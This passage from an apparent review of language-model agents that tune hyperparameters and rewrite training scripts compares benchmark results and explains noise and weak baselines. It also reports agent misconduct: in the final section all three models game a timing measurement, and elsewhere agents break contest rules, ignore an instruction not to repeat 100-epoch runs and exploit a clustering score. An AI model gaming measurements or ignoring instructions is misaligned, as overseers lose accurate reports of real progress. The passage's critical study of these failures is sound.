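| XGBoost, a decision-tree method, 12 settings | 0.9314 | about 13 | 0.9317 (CMA-ES) | 50 |

Li warns that three runs are too few to detect differences below about 0.005, or half a percentage point, so the agent effectively tied on all three tasks while using a quarter to half as many trials. Most of the gain came in the first round. On the fine-tuning task, the first proposal raised validation accuracy by about four points.

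The agent also avoided very poor configurations. On the image task, none of its configurations scored below 15%, compared with 60% of random ones and 33% of SMAC's. But its knowledge also kept it from unusual settings. On XGBoost, every agent run settled on similar, conventional values, whereas CMA-ES found a good configuration elsewhere in the search space. More elaborate searches, such as running several agents in parallel or occasionally accepting a worse result, made no difference.

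Access to the logs seems to have helped. When Li gave a language model only the past configurations and scores, it reached 0.9303 on XGBoost. In all three runs, this simpler version left a setting for unbalanced data near its default, although one class was three times as common as the other. The agent found the imbalance by analysing the results.

A language model's head start may also come from its starting configuration. In *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?*, Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues (2026) tuned traditional classifiers on eight datasets with Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model. The search began with a hand-chosen default that scored 88.7% before the model had proposed anything. Over the next eleven trials, the model's proposals added 0.4 percentage points in cross-validation and nothing on the test data.

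When Rodrigues and colleagues started random search from the same default as the language model, random search caught up by the fifth trial and was 0.37 points ahead by the twelfth. On one dataset, the language model never moved away from the default and scored 73.3% on the test data, compared with 82.4% for random search. Li's fine-tuning result has a different explanation, because the first proposal in that case improved greatly on the default.

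### Thirty tasks with five attempts each

Huai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHPOBench*, took 30 tasks from the published code of machine-learning research. After a baseline run, each agent chose five configurations in turn, with access to the logs and results so far. Most runs used about a tenth of the original training. The score for each task is

score = (last result − baseline) / (published result − baseline)

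with limits at −1 and 1. A score of 0 matches the baseline, and 1 matches the published result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.41 and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.31. The best conventional method, a variant of BOHB, averaged 0.02, random search −0.03 and TPE −0.11.

This comparison puts conventional methods at a disadvantage because it scores the fifth configuration rather than the best of the five. Random search therefore gets the score of a single random configuration. TPE in the Optuna library draws its first ten configurations at random by default, so a version with that default would have chosen all five at random. An engineer would keep the best of the five, and by that measure the gap would probably be smaller. Huai and colleagues also ran the commercial models only once.

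AgentHPOBench gives better evidence on whether language models use feedback. When Huai and colleagues withheld the results of the five trials from Qwen3-32B, an open model, its average score fell from 0.15 to 0.05. Gupta and colleagues found a different outcome when they shuffled results, but their tasks also differed. Even Sonnet 4.6 finished above the baseline on only 23 of the 30 tasks, and its average score on the four language-model tasks was 0.12.

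### Giving the agent a surrogate model

Brunzema and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built Sara, a language-model agent that controls a Bayesian optimiser called lenz. Lenz fits Gaussian processes to the trials so far. Before each trial, Sara can use lenz to propose a configuration, restrict the search to a smaller region, predict the result of a configuration Sara suggests, or check how well the Gaussian processes predict results already measured. These queries don't use up trials. Sara then chooses which configuration to run.

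The test used three neural-network tuning tasks from LCBench, a standard benchmark, with ten seeds each. The table gives the median gap between the best configuration found and the best known one, so lower is better. Ax is Meta's library for conventional Bayesian optimisation.

| Method | Airlines | Covertype | Dionis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobol sequence | 2.29 | 10.40 | 12.52 |
| Ax | 1.30 | 3.63 | 3.01 |
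| LLAMBO | 1.21 | 3.38 | 4.95 |
| Centaur | 2.78 | 9.36 | 15.57 |
| Sara with Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.21 | 3.50 | 2.60 |
| Sara with GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 3.41 | 2.42 |

Centaur, which won on Karpathy's program, did worse here than evenly spaced points on two of the three tasks. Brunzema and colleagues suggest that it starts too slowly because CMA-ES makes the first proposals alone. LLAMBO did much better than before. In this study it used Opus 4.8 with a high level of reasoning and asked the model directly for the next configuration, so it worked more like the fixed-space agent than like a surrogate. Its good results on two tasks suggest that the model and the prompt contributed much to the fixed-space agent's failure.

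LLAMBO depended on information about what it was tuning. On artificial functions with meaningless parameter names, it fell far behind Ax, while Sara roughly kept up with Ax by relying on lenz. Brunzema and colleagues had disguised these functions by renaming the parameters and moving the minimum, but a version of Sara without the surrogate still recognised some well-known ones and used prior knowledge of them.

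The level of reasoning made little difference to Sara's results. However, Sara's instructions required a written rationale for each trial even with reasoning switched off, so this finding does not show whether Qwen3.5's thinking mode would have mattered.

### Newer models on other tasks

The closest test with late-2026 models uses different tasks. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO*, compared agents with conventional optimisers on five kinds of problem, including tuning traditional classifiers. An agent based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap Chinese model, could write and run its own analysis code between trials. It scored 0.554 on the tuning tasks, compared with 0.519 for the same model without tools, 0.432 for Bayesian optimisation with a Gaussian process, 0.361 for CMA-ES and 0.344 for TPE. Average quality over the whole search counts for 70% of this score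 and the final result for 30%, which favours methods that start well.

Stronger models made less difference than one might expect. On a single tuning task, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.617 and the much older Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.616. A Gaussian process scored 0.585, higher than three of the seven language models tested.

Chen and colleagues also measured how much the names help. Across six tasks of several kinds, the agent scored 0.595 with the names and 0.465 when the identities of the task and its parameters were hidden. Adding detailed domain knowledge to the names lowered the score slightly, from 0.595 to 0.569. The extra knowledge helped on two of the tasks but hurt on two others.

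Unlike Brunzema and colleagues, they found no consistent benefit from giving the agent a Gaussian process. Over eight tasks, the agent's average score fell from 0.589 to 0.538 when it had the full set of tools, and it did better on both tuning tasks without the surrogate's suggestions. The agent often wrote its own analysis in Python instead.

The language model may be needed only at the start. In another experiment on a mix of tasks, Chen and colleagues let the agent run the first trials and then switched to TuRBO, a form of Bayesian optimisation that concentrates on a region around the best results. The combination scored 0.570, compared with 0.569 when the agent ran the whole search and 0.475 for TuRBO alone. An engineer could therefore pay for a language model in only the first few trials and use a conventional algorithm for the rest.

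## Agents that rewrite the training script

A hyperparameter search can only choose values for the settings someone has listed, like learning rate and depth. An agent that edits the training script can also make changes nobody listed, such as adding a useful multiplier that the code lacks.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

Karpathy published autoresearch in March 2026. In it, an agent edits a training script of about 630 lines and keeps a change only if a five-minute training run then gets a lower bits-per-byte score.

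The search therefore follows a single path, as Kahn points out in *The Karpathy Loop* (2026). TPE can return to a region it left a hundred trials earlier, but this loop builds only on its current best script. If two changes help together but hurt separately, the agent will find them only if it happens to try both at once.

Because each training run lasts a fixed five minutes, a script can do better by taking faster steps as well as better ones. Halving the batch size, for example, lets the GPU take roughly twice as many steps in the same time. The best script therefore depends on the hardware. VentureBeat describes a network of 35 agents on different machines, in which those with fast GPUs found aggressive learning rates while those on laptops worked on starting weights and normalisation. Within 17 hours these agents had also "rediscovered" several standard techniques that took human researchers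 years to develop. This is less impressive because the language models' training data almost certainly described those techniques.

In one overnight run, Karpathy's agent completed 126 experiments and lowered the loss from 0.9979 to 0.9697 bits per byte. It began by applying changes from an earlier session, such as halving the batch size and adding a ninth layer. This reduction is about twice what TPE achieved in the controlled comparison by Ferreira and colleagues, but the starting scores differed and Karpathy's figure comes from a single session.

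A longer run gives better evidence, because Karpathy tested the result on a larger model. A private version of autoresearch tuned a 12-layer model for two days. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, or 3%. Karpathy then applied all the kept changes to a 24-layer model, which has roughly eight times as many weights in its layers.

The measure was "time to GPT-2", the time a machine with eight H100 GPUs needs to train a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on a combined score from 22 benchmarks. OpenAI's original training run took 168 hours on 32 TPUs and cost about $43,000. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, the agent's changes cut the time by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The new run used about 8% fewer training tokens, so most of the gain came from learning more per token. The rest presumably came from slightly faster training steps.

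This gain looks real. Seven identical runs of the previous record had scored between 0.251 and 0.268, on both sides of GPT-2's 0.257, so Karpathy ran the new version five times. It averaged 0.269. He could have shortened the training further based on that score, but he stopped because the validation loss was only just better than before (0.71808 against 0.71854).

The previous step on the leaderboard was a larger gain. It cut the time by 27%, from 2.76 hours to 2.02, and came mainly from a new training dataset that a user had recommended.

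gu-log's *AI agent started tuning hyperparameters on its own* lists the changes that Karpathy singled out. Most of them were plain tuning:

| What the agent changed | Kind of change |
|---|---|
| Added a missing multiplier to the normalised attention inputs, without which attention was too spread out | New code |
| Added regularisation to the value embeddings, extra token tables that feed the attention layers | New code with a strength to tune |
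| Widened the short attention windows, which Karpathy had forgotten to tune | Tuning |
| Adjusted AdamW's betas, which set how quickly it forgets old gradients | Tuning |
| Adjusted the weight-decay schedule | Tuning |
| Adjusted the starting weights | Tuning |

An engineer could have given the last four to TPE as extra settings, but would not have added a setting for the missing multiplier without first noticing that it was missing. An experienced engineer might have spotted the omission in a code review, but apparently nobody had.

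Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, an older family of methods that automatically search for model designs and settings. He replied that older architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because his agent writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and can look things up on the internet. His own list of changes supports the critics more than his reply suggests. But nobody had to write down a search space for the agent, and writing one is much of the work in using the older methods.

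### The same loop in company systems

Companies soon tried the loop on their own models. Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, reported a 19% gain after 37 overnight experiments on an internal model, according to Kahn. The most detailed account is Amazon's *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which describes twelve weeks and more than 220 experiments on two book recommendation systems.

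One system represents each book as a list of 128 numbers, placing books that the same customers buy close together. The team measured how often a customer's next purchase was among the six nearest books. Each trial took 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs. Engineers had already spent four weeks tuning the system by hand.

| Set-up | Next purchase among the six nearest | Relative to hand tuning |
|---|---|---|
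| Hand-tuned | 3.79% | 1.00 |
| One agent, settings and architecture only | 3.73% | 0.98 |
| One agent, whole training script | 4.17% | 1.10 |
| With an agent that repairs the script | 5.48% | 1.45 |
| With a repair agent and a critic | 6.90% | 1.82 |

An agent that could change only settings and architecture found nothing better than what four weeks of manual work had produced. Access to the whole script helped a little, and the additional agents seem to have helped more. But these set-ups were tried one after another over about ten weeks, and each could build on earlier discoveries, so more time may explain part of the difference. The 6.90% is also the best result from eleven evaluation dates, and the average was 6.18%, or 1.63 times the hand-tuned result.

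The repair agent reads each new script before it runs and rewrites faulty parts. In its first use it corrected 14 bugs, one of which would have run an eight-GPU job on a single GPU for more than ten hours. The critic intervenes only when the best result has improved by less than 8% over five trials. In its most useful message, the critic told the main agent that the problem lay in the input data, not the model. The main agent then described each book by the books bought together with it, and the score rose from 5.48% to 5.98% in three trials.

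Amazon's other system groups books into nested clusters, and each trial took 6 to 52 minutes on one GPU. The agent could change the settings and the architecture but not the rest of the script, and it still nearly doubled the score, from 0.348 to 0.691. The main reason for the contrast may be that engineers had spent only two or three days on the hand-tuned version. Part of the gain may also not reflect better clustering, because the agent learned that splitting the books into more, smaller clusters automatically raises the score. People later redirected the search towards a mix of purchase data and text, which brought the score to 0.735.

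Chandran and colleagues also list what went wrong. The agent trained for 100 epochs at least six times, although it had been told that this caused overfitting and not to try it again. In one run, eleven trials in a row failed because the evaluation program exceeded its ten-minute limit, until a person stepped in. The agent also ignored cost, treating a 15-hour run on many GPUs much like a half-hour test. About 65% of the trials on the cheaper system were productive, which is tolerable at a few dollars per trial, but a trial on the other system cost about 760 times as much.

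*Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (Ray, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how often such a loop helps, because it covers 100 production pipelines. The team built its loop at LinkedIn without using Karpathy's code. The loop usually runs four trials in parallel, all starting from the same best version, and once all have finished, it adopts the best one if it is an improvement. Each search took two to three days. Afterwards, 28 of the 100 pipelines did better on data not used in the search.

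Some of those gains came from ordinary changes. Widening the two hidden layers of one small classifier from 24 and 12 units to 64 and 32 improved its main accuracy measure by 1.2%. A simpler network and retuned training gave a recommendation model a 9.3% gain after 49 trials. Ray and colleagues do not say whether they measured that gain on fresh data.

The loop takes much more compute with larger models. *MLE Agents* (2026) describes an agent that edits the configuration and code of a large recommendation system. Each trial used 64 GPUs, and the median trial in the later campaign took about three and a half hours, including the wait for machines. The experiments used about 360,000 GPU-hours in total, enough for 4.3 million of Karpathy's five-minute trials.

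### The NanoGPT speedrun

Outsiders cannot check how well a company tuned its baseline. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that Keller Jordan started, avoids this problem because all the code and records are open. Contestants train a language model with 124 million weights until its validation loss reaches 3.28. In the original version, the fastest time on eight H100 GPUs wins. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses the contest to compare agents' contributions with people's (METR, 2026).

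In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (January 2026), Si, Yang and colleagues tested whether language models can learn from the results of their own research ideas. One model proposes ideas in words and writes the code for them, and a scheduler runs the experiments on GPUs. On the speedrun task, the model proposes 80 ideas per round. Some combine earlier ideas that beat the baseline, and others must differ from everything in the prompt. The share of combinations starts at half and grows over the rounds.

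After ten rounds, Claude Opus 4.5 had cut the training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The best human entry at the time took 2.1 minutes, a 17-fold speed-up from the same starting point. The model's search minimised the loss after 25 minutes of training rather than the time to reach a loss of 3.28, which the team measured only for the final script. The winning script combined changes to the architecture, retuned hyperparameters and an average of the weights from several points in training.

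With GPT-5, searching with feedback clearly beat taking the best of an equal number of ideas that the model proposed without seeing any results. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving after a few rounds, and only Opus 4.5 kept finding better scripts. Sonnet proposed far more hyperparameter changes than the other models, which worked well on a second task, improving the training of a small model for mathematical reasoning. Sonnet simplified the standard method and tuned it carefully. By the second round it had raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment.

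Si and colleagues also used the results to train the idea-proposing model with reinforcement learning. Its ideas improved on average, but its best idea, the only one that matters for research, did not. The model had learned to propose a few simple changes that reliably ran, and its reasoning became shorter.

Agents gain much less when they start from the human record. *PACEvolve* (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to cut a script's running time from 142.8 seconds to 140.2, a gain of 1.8%. Retuned hyperparameters saved 0.7 of the 2.6 seconds, and a new schedule for the length of text the model attends to saved another 0.6, so about half of the gain came from tuning in a broad sense.

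NanoGPT-Bench, a test by the company Intology, gives agents an older version of the script and compares their progress with what people achieved from the same starting point in five months. The agents recovered 9.3% of the human progress and mostly tuned hyperparameters (Backlist, *NanoGPT-Bench*). By June 2026 the company Recursive was reporting the best results yet on both nanochat and the speedrun from a single automated system (CLS, 2026, *Excited to share these preliminary results on our internal autoresearch system*).

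The contest's optimiser track is closer to pure tuning. The model architecture and the data are fixed, and contestants may change only the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule, the starting weights and related settings such as weight decay. The entry that reaches a loss of 3.28 in the fewest steps wins, however long each step takes, so an optimiser may do far more arithmetic per step than would be practical. Contestants must also repeat their runs and pass a statistical test to guard against lucky seeds.

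Ordinary tuning matters a lot on this track. Backlist's *I just submitted a PR to modded-nanogpt with better hyperparams* records a post by a contestant who cut the baseline for the Muon optimiser from 3,325 steps to 3,250 with better hyperparameters alone. The contestant warned that weak baselines can make any idea look promising.

### Two agents with access to other people's ideas

In May 2026 the AI company Prime Intellect published *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun*, which compares two agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, over two weeks on the optimiser track. The agents could read other contestants' public entries. Together they made about 10,000 training runs, which took about 14,000 hours of H200 GPU time.

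| Stage | Opus 4.7, steps | GPT-5.5, steps |
|---|---|---|
| First run | 3,100 | 3,296 |
| After the agents exchanged their best ideas | – | 3,205 |
| Only new ideas allowed | no gain | no gain |
| Second run | 3,040 | 3,037 |
| Third run | 2,930 | 2,950 |

Both agents finished ahead of the human record of 2,990 steps, Opus by 2%. Human contestants had overtaken both agents before the third run, and the agents then built on those newer entries. Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that another contestant had published, was central to the winning script. Both the 2,990-step and the 2,930-step entries also drew on PowerCool, a power-law learning-rate schedule that one of OpenAI's models had found in an internal speedrun, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

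Opus found Contra-Muon only because the agent had stopped working and the team restarted it. After the restart, Opus looked through the latest public entries, which neither agent reliably did during a run. In the stage that allowed only new ideas, each proposal had to pass a check against the leaderboard, published papers and earlier runs. Both agents produced plenty of proposals, but none improved the baseline.

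The agents were much better at combining and tuning known methods. Opus's final settings include a learning rate of 0.0375 and a weight decay of 0.025 for Muon, and a lower limit on the size of each update relative to the weights. Opus also set the learning-rate schedule to 3,050 steps although the run ends at 2,930, so training stops before the learning rate finishes falling.

The team intervened about 100 times, mostly just to check what an agent was doing. Other interventions corrected an agent that had broken the rules or become stuck on one method. In an important early correction, the team told the agents to keep improving on every new record, because they had assumed the goal was only to beat 3,500 steps. Claude Code also kept stopping to ask for directions, despite instructions to continue, and lost about 22 hours that way in the first run. Codex almost never stopped, but it could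 spend hours adjusting the same few hyperparameters.

Some of the agents' mistakes were in tuning. They often tried a new optimiser without retuning the learning rate, and gave up on it when it did badly. Prime Intellect says the agents may have dropped the optimiser SOAP too early in the first run. Both winning scripts in the third run use SOAP for some of the weights, which suggests that the agents were wrong to drop it. Codex also stopped some training runs before the learning rate had fallen, even though the loss drops most towards the end.

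The agents also tended to add components and rarely removed any. They used only about 5% of their runs to test whether the script would do as well without some part of it. When the team had Opus run these tests thoroughly and retune some settings, the record improved by about 20 steps, a third of its final lead over the human entry.

### Eighteen models without the internet

In August 2026 Prime Intellect repeated the experiment under stricter conditions. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 runs by 18 models on the same track, with each run on a machine with eight H200 GPUs. The agents had no internet access. They received a tuned Muon script and were told only that a better method existed.

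To claim a record, an agent had to train its script eight times on fixed seeds and get an average loss below 3.27859. That threshold is 0.00141 below the target of 3.28, which makes the chance of passing by luck about one in a thousand and implies a standard deviation of about 0.0013 between single runs. The leaderboard had accepted the baseline script at 3,250 steps, but the script needed 3,290 under this rule. The claimed step count for the latest human entry was 2,600, which left a gap of 690 steps to close.

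Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, closing 564 steps of the 690-step gap, or 82%. If the human entry also needed 40 more steps under the stricter rule, the share closed would be 87%. The table shows selected results. Kimi K3 appears twice because the team ran it in two agent programs, its developer's Kimi Code and Prime Intellect's Prime Agent.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result, steps | Days of work | Share of gap closed |
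|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 in Prime Agent | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52% |
| Kimi K3 in Kimi Code | 3,135 | 2,974 | 5.1 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3,120 | 3,105 | 2.0 | 27% |
| GLM 5.2 | 3,200 | 3,150 | 1.8 | 20% |
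| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8% |

Fable 5 had a large lead over Opus 5 partly because it had more time. After 24 hours they were only 35 steps apart, less than the typical difference of 54 between two runs of the same model. Fable 5 made half of its gain on the first day and needed more than a week for the other half. The team usually started three runs per model and continued only the most promising one, so these are best results, not averages. Even so, Fable 5 and Opus 5 led the other models whether the team counted hours, experiments or words written. The gap between them and the weakest models is far too large to be chance.

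GPT-5.5 took part in both experiments. In May, when it could read public entries and people could correct it, it reached 2,950 steps. In August it stopped at 3,234, though it also had much less time. The difference still suggests that many of the gains in May came from other contestants' ideas. Fable 5, however, beat May's best result by about 200 steps without internet access.

Nearly all the models came up with similar ideas, such as keeping the learning rate high for longer, limiting how large weights and updates may become, and averaging the weights near the end. They differed in how they ran and interpreted experiments. Weaker models rejected a whole family of methods after a single run, or treated a crash in their own code as proof that an idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice gave up a useful normalisation method because of its own scaling bugs.

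The stronger models first measured the noise in their results. The instructions gave a noise estimate that was slightly too high. In 62 of roughly 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself instead of relying on that estimate, and most of the best results came from these runs. In 42 runs, the agent also noticed that repeating a script with the same seed still changes the loss slightly, because GPU arithmetic is not perfectly repeatable. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent can detect smaller differences between two scripts by running both with the same seed, without using more compute.

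The agents also used their trials carefully. They typically tested a promising change once, repeated it on three seeds if the result was borderline, and ran all eight seeds only when success was likely.

Retuning after each change was just as important, since the settings interact. Opus 5 set a record by retuning one of the optimiser's averaging constants after other parts of the script had changed. Kimi K3 removed two mechanisms that had produced its previous record, because a new normalisation method had made them useless. When Fable 5 could no longer find a single change that helped, it tested pairs of changes that each made the loss worse alone, and found some that improved it together. Karpathy's rule of keeping or reverting one change at a time would have discarded both changes in such a pair. One late retest of this kind saved 31 steps.

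Some models ran small simulations before using the GPUs. One of Kimi K3's shows why the real test is still necessary. Muon modifies each update so that it acts about equally strongly in every direction. It does this by repeatedly applying a polynomial to the strengths x:

x → a x + b x³ + c x⁵

After six rounds, the usual coefficients leave the strengths between 0.68 and 1.13. Kimi K3 searched for better coefficients and brought all the strengths to between 0.9991 and 1.0009, almost exactly the ideal value of 1. But the training run ended with a loss of 3.2890 instead of 3.2868. The difference is small enough to be chance, but the more exact method clearly brought no large gain, and Kimi K3 dropped it.

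None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Every ingredient of the winning scripts resembles something in the literature, even though the models could not look anything up. In a few trial runs with a tool for searching papers, the models were, if anything, slightly less creative. Prime Intellect cannot tell whether the lack of novelty comes from a limit of the models or from the nature of the contest, but the contest may well be part of the reason. A new optimiser usually needs its own learning rate and weight decay before it can beat a well-tuned old one, so an agent that judges ideas by their first few runs will tend to prefer variations on what it already has.

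## Telling real gains from noise, weak baselines and gamed measurements

A tuner that keeps the best of several hundred trials will almost always report a gain, even if none of its changes had any effect. The winning trial may have had a lucky seed or happened to suit the validation data, or the baseline may have been poorly tuned. An agent that edits code can also change what the score measures.

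### The best of 100 equal configurations

Suppose that 100 configurations are equally good and each gets one training run. Their losses still differ because of seed noise, which is roughly normal with some standard deviation σ. The best run is at most x standard deviations better than average only if all 100 runs are, so

P(lead of the best run ≤ x) = Φ(x)¹⁰⁰

where Φ(x) is again the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The mean of this distribution is about 2.5. The winner therefore looks 2.5σ better than it is, and a second run of the same configuration will on average lose the entire lead. The size of this illusion grows slowly with the number of trials:

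| Equally good configurations | 5 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average lead of the best, in σ | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.9 |

On the optimiser track of the NanoGPT speedrun, the final loss varies between runs of the same script with a standard deviation of about 0.0013. The best of 100 such runs would seem to lower the loss by 0.0033 by chance.

In a real search the configurations differ, and part of the winner's lead is genuine. If their true losses also follow a normal distribution, with standard deviation τ, the genuine share of the lead is on average

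τ² / (τ² + σ²)

When the true differences between configurations are three times as large as the noise, 90% of the best one's measured lead is real, but only 10% is real when the differences are a third as large as the noise. A search often starts with very unequal configurations and ends with nearly equal ones, so its last few improvements are the least reliable.

Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, retrained their best configurations with new seeds to measure how much luck had helped the winning runs. The original runs were about one standard deviation better than the average rerun. One of their searches took about 1,500 trials. If all those configurations had been equally good, the best run would have led by more than three standard deviations through chance alone. The configurations evidently differed enough for the tuner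 to find mostly real improvements.

A loop like Karpathy's, which keeps a change whenever the score beats the previous best, also accumulates useless changes. If 100 changes do nothing, the first has a one-in-two chance of beating the baseline's score, the second has a one-in-three chance of beating both earlier scores, and so on. The loop will keep about four of the 100, or about six if there are 700. Karpathy's two-day run kept about 20 of 700, and the combined gain carried over to a larger model, so luck can explain only part of the result. A lucky score can also make the loop reject small real improvements later, because they have to beat a score that the current script could not repeat.

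### Fresh seeds, margins and test sets

The obvious remedy is to train the winner again with new seeds and ignore the run that won. The baseline needs the same number of runs. For a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of size δ, each script needs about

k = 16 (σ / δ)²

runs, if the noise level is known. With five-minute runs on one GPU, the cost is as follows:

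| Real gain | Runs of each script | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 4 | 40 minutes |
| 1σ | 16 | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 0.5σ | 63 | 10.5 hours |
| 0.25σ | 252 | 42 hours |

Repeating runs only for the best few configurations avoids most of the compute needed to repeat them for every configuration. Testing 100 configurations with eight seeds each would take 800 runs, but running each one once and then rerunning the best five with eight new seeds takes 140.

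Some agent systems now check for noise automatically. The system in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) measures the seed noise before crediting any improvement. It tests each change on one seed, then reruns the best result on new seeds and credits it only if the gain clearly exceeds the noise. The team of agents in *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) repeats a result on a second seed if the improvement is within the measured noise. This is a weak test because, if the old script's recorded score is typical, a useless change has about a one-in-four chance of beating it on both seeds.

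Fixing the seed does not reliably remove the noise. Melis and colleagues found that GPU rounding differences changed results almost as much as new seeds did, although Prime Intellect's agents found a much smaller effect on the speedrun.

Requiring a significance margin takes no additional runs. Keeping the chance of any false discovery among 100 changes at 5% would require each change to beat the baseline's true loss by about 3.3σ. But a real gain of 1σ would pass in only about 1% of trials, and much of tuning consists of gains that small. It therefore makes more sense to use a low margin to select candidates, then confirm them with fresh seeds. Prime Intellect's eight-run rule combines repeated runs with a margin. A script has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing it by luck, but if an agent submits twenty scripts, the chance that at least one does so is about one in fifty.

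Repeating runs with new seeds does not protect against overfitting to the validation data, because every run is scored on the same examples. With 1,000 validation questions and an accuracy near 90%, the choice of questions alone gives a standard error of almost one percentage point. A configuration that happens to suit those questions will probably suit them again with a new seed. Checking the configuration on an untouched test set can reveal this and takes almost no compute, but it works properly only once, because if the agent sees the test score and continues tuning, the test set becomes more validation data.

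Published error bars often cover only the choice of test questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a fine-tuning study, repeated a run changing only the seed and found that the variation from training was about twice as large as this sampling error.

Melis and colleagues estimated two sources of noise in perplexity, a measure of a language model's uncertainty. A perplexity of 60 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words. Training noise was 0.4 or 0.5 points, depending on the dataset, and the finite size of the validation and test sets added between 0.12 and 0.3. They concluded that a difference of 1.0 between two models was reliable.

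### Weak baselines

Researchers usually spend weeks tuning a new method, and often take the old method's settings from an earlier paper. The new method can then score higher without being better. This can happen without cheating, since developing a method involves trying it many times.

Melis and colleagues showed how much this had distorted research on language models. Papers had reported better results for several newer designs than for the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which dates from 1997. The team used Google's Vizier to tune the LSTM and two of its successors, with the same method and limits on model size for all three. The successors were the recurrent highway network and NAS, a design found by an automatic search over thousands of designs. The table gives test perplexity on Penn Treebank, a small collection of news text, for models with 24 to 28 million weights. Lower perplexity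 is better.

| Design | Best earlier result | After equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM moved from last place to first, gaining nearly eleven points. The others gained about three to four, probably because their inventors had already tuned them well. On a third dataset, which required predicting single characters, the LSTM and the highway network were nearly equal. The team could do only about a tenth of the usual training there, so that result is weaker evidence about either design.

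Weak baselines also affect claims about faster optimisers. Inventors of new optimisers have often reported training language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, traced many of these comparisons to one AdamW configuration from the published GPT-3 recipe. On a model with about 100 million weights, retuning the learning rate alone made that baseline nearly twice as fast.

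They then tuned each of eleven optimisers separately. For one hyperparameter at a time, they tried a list of values and kept a new one only if the validation loss fell by more than 0.003. They repeated this until nothing helped. To turn differences in loss into speed, they fitted a curve to AdamW's results and calculated

speed-up = tokens AdamW needs to reach a given loss / tokens the other optimiser needs

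Wen and colleagues found no optimiser more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW. The best, including Muon and SOAP, were 1.4 times as fast on models with 130 million weights but only 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion. At the larger size they no longer improved on AdamW's benchmark results, and after the longest runs AdamW averaged 67.2% and Muon 67.0%. Extrapolating to seven billion weights, Wen and colleagues predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW. SOAP's inventors had tuned their baseline, and the speedup they claimed, 1.4 times, was among the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

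Comparing two optimisers with identical settings can be unfair because each may work best with different ones. The Lion optimiser works best with a weight decay of about 0.6, and AdamW with 0.1. Wen and colleagues also found that doubling SOAP's learning rate from its best value erased its advantage over a weaker optimiser.

The ranking by Wen and colleagues also has limits, because tuning one setting at a time can miss changes that help only in combination. Muon beat an optimiser called Mars in their comparison but ranked below it in another large comparison, by Semenov and colleagues. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size, which fits the finding by Dang and colleagues that the best optimiser depends on batch size.

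The agents in the NanoGPT speedrun train a model with 124 million weights, close to the size at which Wen and colleagues measured the largest speed-ups. Because the speed-ups shrink as models grow, a change that saves hundreds of steps in the speedrun, even when repeated on eight seeds, may help a laboratory's large models very little.

### A 22% gain that shrank to 7.6%

In a 2026 study, Fulcrum, which is developing a benchmark of AI research ability, tested agents on a contest where weak baselines and gamed measurements both appeared. The agents had to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, as quickly as possible on one GPU. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each made five attempts, with 100 million tokens per attempt and no internet access.

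Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on the existing record of 1.98 seconds, so Fulcrum let them start from an older script by Keller Jordan that takes 2.59 seconds. The measured gains over that script were about 23%. Most of that came from shortening the training schedule from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9.0 and 9.75, and most of the rest came from other hyperparameters.

Fulcrum had deliberately lengthened the starting schedule because, in earlier tests, the original script sometimes missed 94% by chance and the agents wasted time trying to repair it. Part of the 23% therefore came from removing slack that the evaluators had added. Any baseline that nobody had tuned for speed would inflate the result in the same way.

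Fable 5 started from the record itself and measured a gain of 22.0%. Much of that gain came from changes that affected what the timer measured without making training more efficient. Fulcrum removed those changes from the best script, ran it 200 times and got 1.828 seconds, a real gain of 7.6%. All three models gamed the measurement to some extent, Fable 5 most often and most skilfully.

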